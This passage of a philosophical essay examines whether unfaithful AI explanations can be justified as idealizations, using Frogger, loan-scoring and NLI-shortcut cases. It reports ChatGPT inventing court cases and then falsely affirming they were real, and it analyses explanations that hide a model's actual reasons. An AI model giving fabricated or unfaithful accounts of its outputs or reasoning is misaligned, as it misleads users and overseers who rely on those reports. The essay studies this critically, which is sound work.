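*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) applies the objection to chatbots. When a user asks for an explanation of an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. Sarkar argues that this text can't reflect the parameters, training data or activations behind the output, because the model has no access to information about them. He calls this text an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. In a well-known incident, New York lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT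 had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and could be found in legal databases.

A network can reuse intermediate results from computing its answer when it writes the explanation, so "cannot" is too strong, even though imitating human explanations doesn't train it to do this.

The two critics also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Sarkar accepts LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the answers of a complicated one, as an explanation of the real mechanism. Rudin argues against methods of exactly this kind.

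### Can these explanations be idealizations?

Defenders of such methods mostly dispute the second premise. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argues that if I think vandals burned down my house when the cause was faulty wiring, I don't understand why it burned down. But an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, can surely understand why it collapsed. Páez concludes that researchers should aim for understanding, which some falsehoods allow, and borrows Elgin's idea that a representation can be "true enough" for a purpose.

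An invented reason could be almost exactly right, as Newtonian physics is about the forces on a bridge, or entirely wrong, like blaming vandals for a fire they had nothing to do with. Páez doesn't excuse every invented reason. He discusses the Frogger rationalizations and says that explanations in ordinary language are not factive, "regardless of how plausible they appear". He requires the simple models he defends to be as faithful as possible, with their limitations fully disclosed.

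Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives a more careful version of the objection, which is that explanation models compute a different function from the original model and sometimes disagree with it, so they probably don't provide much understanding. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that explanation models have both faults but denies that this prevents understanding, because the ideal gas law has the same faults and still helps us understand gases.

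His main example is LIME. To explain why a bank's model refused a loan, it works like this:

1. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a different income or debt, for example.
2. The bank's model decides each copy.
3. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to these decisions, giving more importance to copies that are close to the original.
4. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

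The bank's model may not use a weighted sum. Fleisher argues that the sum is still a useful idealization because it is simple, shows which features make no difference by giving them zero weight, and focuses on the small changes that interest an applicant. In one case, LIME revealed that an image classifier was using the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies.

This defence doesn't transfer easily to free-text explanations. LIME fits its weights to the model's own decisions, so a user can measure how often the two disagree. A system like WT5 is instead trained to match explanations that people wrote. Such an explanation can be simple and focused without having any connection to the model's decision.

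Fleisher considers a similar worry, that explanation models might be "just-so stories", and replies that people should judge them as they judge scientific models, by their predictions and other evidence. That standard is fair for free-text explanations too, but they have to pass such tests before anyone can call them idealizations.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) also defends approximate explanations, provided that scientists acknowledge their limits and test them, but it explicitly excludes generative models. Even methods that query the model can fail. The paper cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves.

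### Sullivan's criteria

In 2021, a Dutch health institute modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a falsehood like this from the ones in the ideal gas law. Her answer for AI explanations is a series of checks:

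- Purpose: what is the explanation for, and is that appropriate here? It might help someone understand a decision, or help her get a different one.
- Practice: what kind of idealization is it, and why does that kind suit the purpose? Sullivan's main example is Strevens's kind, which distorts only what makes no difference.
- Ideals and rules: what standard does this practice set, and does the explanation pass a test of it?
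- Presentation: do readers understand the purpose and limits of what they receive?

An explanation that fails any check, or that serves one purpose while its presentation suggests another, risks being deceptive.

For the third check, Sullivan proposes three possible rules. Let b be the original model and e the explanation model. The "map" rule requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x. The "elimination" rule requires that the decision stay the same when any set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant is removed from the full set X, so b(X − Y) = b(X). The "prob" rule requires only that one of the other rules holds with probability above some threshold.

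The rule given in an explanation can differ from the rule the model follows. Suppose a bank's model starts each applicant at 100 points, subtracts 2 for every £1,000 of debt and 30 for living in certain districts, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant from one of those districts owes £12,000, so she gets 100 − 24 − 30 = 46 and the bank refuses her. She receives the explanation that the bank lends only to people who owe £5,000 or less.

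That is exactly right for everyone in her district. If 90 of every 100 applicants come from such districts, the explanation agrees with the model at least 90% of the time, so it passes "map" with a threshold of 80%. But it fails "elimination" because it leaves out the decisive feature, her postcode. Without the postcode deduction, she would have 76 points and get the loan. The high rate of agreement does not show this omission.

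Sullivan thinks that LIME and SHAP often fail her checks. In one comparison, even the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and researchers have built models for which neither LIME nor SHAP revealed the most important feature. As one remedy, she suggests using several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same bond. But someone would have to decide what to do when the methods disagree, and several explanations might confuse an ordinary reader.

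### Four cases

Someone might still justify relying on a false explanation in one of four ways. It may be close enough to the truth for the purpose. It may correctly show which changes would alter the answer. It may treat the system as if it had beliefs and aims, and so help people predict it. Or it may be false about the system but true about the reasons that support the answer. These grounds give different results in the following cases:

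- The truck: the Frogger program moves left, and a separate network writes "I moved to avoid the truck".
- The loan: the applicant with £12,000 of debt reads that she owes too much, and nothing about her postcode.
- The shortcut: a network labels two sentences about a dog "contradiction" because the second contains the word "asleep". It explains that a dog can't carry something in its sleep, which is a sound argument for the label.
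- The empty text: a model picks an option and writes "This is the most relevant option", as it might for any other.

| Ground | Truck | Loan | Shortcut | Empty text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close enough to the truth | Yes, if the truck was a main influence | Only as advice on getting a loan | No | No |
| Right about which changes matter | Yes, if the move depended on the truck | For debt but not postcode | No | No |
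| Treats the system as having beliefs and aims | For watching, but not for repairs | No | Only while the shortcut works | No |
| True of the reasons for the answer | Yes, if the truck was in the way | Perhaps, but she needs the bank's actual reason | Yes | No |

### Close enough for the purpose

The Frogger program's choice depends on its estimates for all the moves, and each estimate may depend on all of the program's input. If staying put had a low estimate mainly because of the truck, "to avoid the truck" is a reasonable summary for a spectator. But the program's input may include only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog. If the truck was outside that area, it played no part in the move, and the explanation is false.

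The explanation about debt is close enough to the truth if the applicant only wants to know how to get a loan. If she pays off £7,000, she will have 60 points and the model will approve her. But the explanation doesn't adequately account for why the bank refused her, because she lost 30 points for her postcode and 24 for her debt.

Sullivan allows an explanation to leave out the decisive feature if its purpose is to advise people how to change the outcome and they know this. For example, the bank could write "you would qualify if you owed £5,000 or less" instead of "we refused you because of your debt". She warns that such advice has to work in the real world as well as in the model. If the applicant pays off the debt by selling the car she drives to work, she may lose her income. A more realistic model would take that risk into account.

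In the shortcut case, the explanation mentions sleep, so it has some connection to what happened. But it wrongly suggests that the network compared the two sentences, and a user would rely on that suggestion when deciding whether to trust the network's other labels. The empty text has no content that could be close to the truth or far from it, so it isn't false in any useful sense.

This justification also requires some way to tell how far the explanation is from the truth. We can compare the gas law with a more accurate equation. In the loan example, someone with access to the model can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes. A reader who has only the explanation can't do either.

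### Right about which changes matter

Bokulich and Woodward allow an explanation to be wrong about a mechanism if it is right about what depends on what. This suits the truck case, because a researcher can test the dependence by replaying the position without the truck. If the program then doesn't move, the original move depended on the truck, even if the program had nothing resembling an intention to avoid it.

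The loan explanation correctly implies that owing less would help the applicant, but it doesn't show that she would get the loan with the same debt in another district. It would lead her to expect the wrong result for a friend elsewhere who owes £15,000 and got the loan.

The shortcut explanation fails more clearly. Suppose the first sentence is "A dog is sleeping by the fire" and the second is "A dog is asleep". Anyone who believed the explanation would expect "entailment", but the network would still respond to "asleep" and output "contradiction". The empty text doesn't imply that any particular change would matter, so it can't be right or wrong about the effect of this one.

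People can test this ground without knowing how the model works inside, but Páez thinks it isn't enough. He distinguishes a functional understanding of an alarm clock (it beeps because its owner set it to wake her) from a mechanistic one (it beeps because a circuit closed). He writes that settling for functional understanding of an AI system means trusting it like "a reliable oracle". The patterns people have observed may not hold for new kinds of data, and they may not show who was at fault when an unexpected decision hurts somebody.

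Páez is right that the evidence covers only the conditions people have tested. If nobody has tested the Frogger program on a map with faster trucks, its earlier moves are weak evidence of what it will do there. But he also asks for some understanding of the model's inner workings, and even specialists only partly understand how a large language model works. A well-tested account of which changes affect the model's behavior may be the best explanation available, and it is good enough for someone who stays within the tested conditions.

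### As if it had beliefs and aims

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics to work out what its circuits will do. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes nothing will break. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as a rational player that has certain information and wants to win, and predicts that it will make the best move. Dennett thought that someone playing against the best programs of the time could hardly use anything but the intentional stance.

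In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict a system's behavior by deciding to treat it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

The truck case is almost the same as one of Dennett's own examples, in which a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We expect the mouse to go for the cheese because we assume it knows where the cat is and wants to avoid it. A spectator can predict what a well-trained frog will do in the same way.

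The intentional stance fails where a system is poorly designed, because it assumes that the design is good. A program that receives only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog can't respond to a truck four squares away. A player who wanted to avoid trucks would watch for it, so someone taking the intentional stance would predict the wrong move. Dennett also says that the right stance depends on one's role. He would use the intentional stance to play against a computer, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it. Some participants in the Frogger studies hoped to use the explanations to fix the agent's mistakes, which would have required knowing about its design.

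In the loan case, taking the intentional stance means treating the model as a sensible lender that wants its money back. Such a lender would worry about debt, which makes the explanation believable. But an applicant who suspects that the model treats her district unfairly is questioning whether it is a sensible lender, and assuming that it is one would hide the fault she is looking for.

The shortcut raises the same problem, because someone who treats the network as a competent reader will predict its labels correctly only until the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The empty text ascribes no belief or aim that could help someone predict the labels. Dennett says that astrologers' predictions sometimes seem to come true because they are so vague that almost any event could confirm them, and "this is the most relevant option" is vague in the same way.

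It is also unclear whether the intentional stance involves a falsehood. In 1971, Dennett wrote that his definition of intentional systems doesn't say they "really have beliefs and desires". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. But by 1981, Dennett held that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer in the fullest sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a position between these views, treating the usefulness of the stance as good evidence that AI systems really are agents with aims.

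If Dennett's later view is right, "I moved to avoid the truck" may be true, in which case no one needs to justify relying on a falsehood. But for it to be true, ascribing that aim to the program has to predict its moves across many situations, and it isn't enough that the sentence sounds like something an agent would say.

Language models are harder to predict by attributing beliefs to them than frogs or mice are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A belief that explains a model's answer in one conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of its answers in the next.

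### True of something else

The dog example is the best case for the fourth ground. The argument that a dog can't carry something in its sleep supports the label no matter how the network chose it, and any reader can check the argument. Someone who relies on the argument isn't relying on a falsehood, because she uses only the claim about dogs. But it gives her no reason to trust the network's label for the next pair.

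"I moved to avoid the truck" can work in a similar way. If a truck was coming, a viewer can learn that moving left was a good idea, whatever made the program do it. The empty text contains no reason for the answer, so it fails on this ground, as it does on all the others.

A false explanation can be unacceptable even if it gives a good reason for the decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan because of her postcode but tells her it was because of her debt. If people with a lot of debt really are more likely to default, debt would be a sensible reason to refuse her. But Fleisher argues that a bank owes applicants the reason that actually led to the decision, and that giving another fails to respect their right to an explanation. The applicant can only challenge the use of her postcode if she knows about it.

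People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a true claim about the model as a claim about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider a model that makes accurate predictions and an explanation that accurately describes the model. Comparing the predictions with what happens shows whether the model is reliable, and comparing the explanation with the model shows whether the explanation is faithful. Neither comparison shows that the model works the same way as what it predicts. For example, a model might predict rain well from the number of people carrying umbrellas. A faithful explanation would mention umbrellas, but umbrellas don't cause rain.

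Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, which scientists then have to test with other evidence. The same applies to unfaithful explanations. Anyone who wants to learn about the subject has to check the claim against the subject itself, even if the explanation has been shown to be faithful to the model.

### Who has to know?

Páez and Sullivan both compare explanations to a subway map, which distorts distances and tunnels but helps passengers find their way. The map works because most passengers use it only to choose trains. A visitor who reads it as a street map may ride several stops to a place that was a five-minute walk away.

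In the same way, it isn't enough for only the developer to know that an explanation is false. Sullivan says the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to understand where it idealizes, while many people who read AI explanations know little about how the systems work. If the bank knows about the postcode and the applicant doesn't, the bank's knowledge doesn't protect her, and it makes the explanation look more like a deception than a mistake.

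How much it matters that a reader doesn't know an explanation is false depends on what she does with it. A spectator who takes the sentence about the truck literally may lose nothing, but a programmer may look for a fault in the wrong place. The applicant who believes her explanation may give up a valid complaint. The reader of the argument about dogs still learns that the label is right, but may then trust the network too much. The empty text can only give a reader unearned confidence, and it has no effect on a reader who knows it is empty.

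Sarkar recommends that a chatbot asked to explain its output should warn the user that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the output, labelled as such. In support, he cites studies in which guiding questions improved reading comprehension and explanations phrased as questions helped people spot faulty logic. These studies suggest that small changes in presentation can help, but they didn't test this warning.

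The warning "This is not an explanation of my previous response" is also too general. A chemist knows that the gas law leaves out the attraction between molecules, and that this matters at high pressure, but a reader can't learn from the warning what is wrong with an explanation or when it matters. Sometimes the warning would even be false, because some explanations are accurate. It would be more useful to tell the loan applicant that the letter lists only the things she can change and may leave out others that affected the decision.

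### Arguments to assess or reports to act on?

In a July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, not as accurate accounts of a model's reasoning. They would judge explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people decide and act, but would still assess faithfulness because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

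That rule is too strict for the argument about the dog, which anyone can check. It is right for the loan if the applicant decides not to complain because she thinks her postcode played no part. The rule should apply only when the action depends on the claim that the explanation gets wrong.

The uses that Herrewijnen and colleagues propose differ in this respect. One is deliberation, in which several language models argue for different options and a person decides. If the models don't decide anything, there is no model decision to misreport, so their arguments don't need to be faithful. The arguments still have to be sound, and the person has to be able to judge them. But if the system also shows a doctor which diagnosis a model prefers, the doctor may start to rely on that preference, and it then matters whether the stated reasons are what led to it.

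Another use is to translate a technical explanation into plain language. The text has to be faithful to the technical explanation, which has to be faithful to the model. Either step can go wrong. For example, LIME might correctly give debt a large weight, but the language model might add that the applicant has been missing payments. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the language model can write and checking the result, because a fluent but unfaithful account may mislead people more than no explanation would.

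They also suggest that developers, regulators and the people affected could use self-explanations to investigate or challenge automated decisions. For this use, the explanation must correctly describe how the model reached its decision, and a sound argument for the decision is not enough. They accept that self-explanations alone are insufficient when a system makes high-stakes decisions without human oversight. A regulator investigating the bank might be worse off with the explanation about debt than with none, because it would give her a believable reason to stop looking.

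Herrewijnen and colleagues haven't tested their proposals, but they suggest experiments comparing people's decisions with and without explanations. In the loan example, if applicants only tried to qualify, the explanation about debt could look excellent because anyone who followed it would succeed. Experimenters would also have to ask some applicants to decide whether the refusal was fair.
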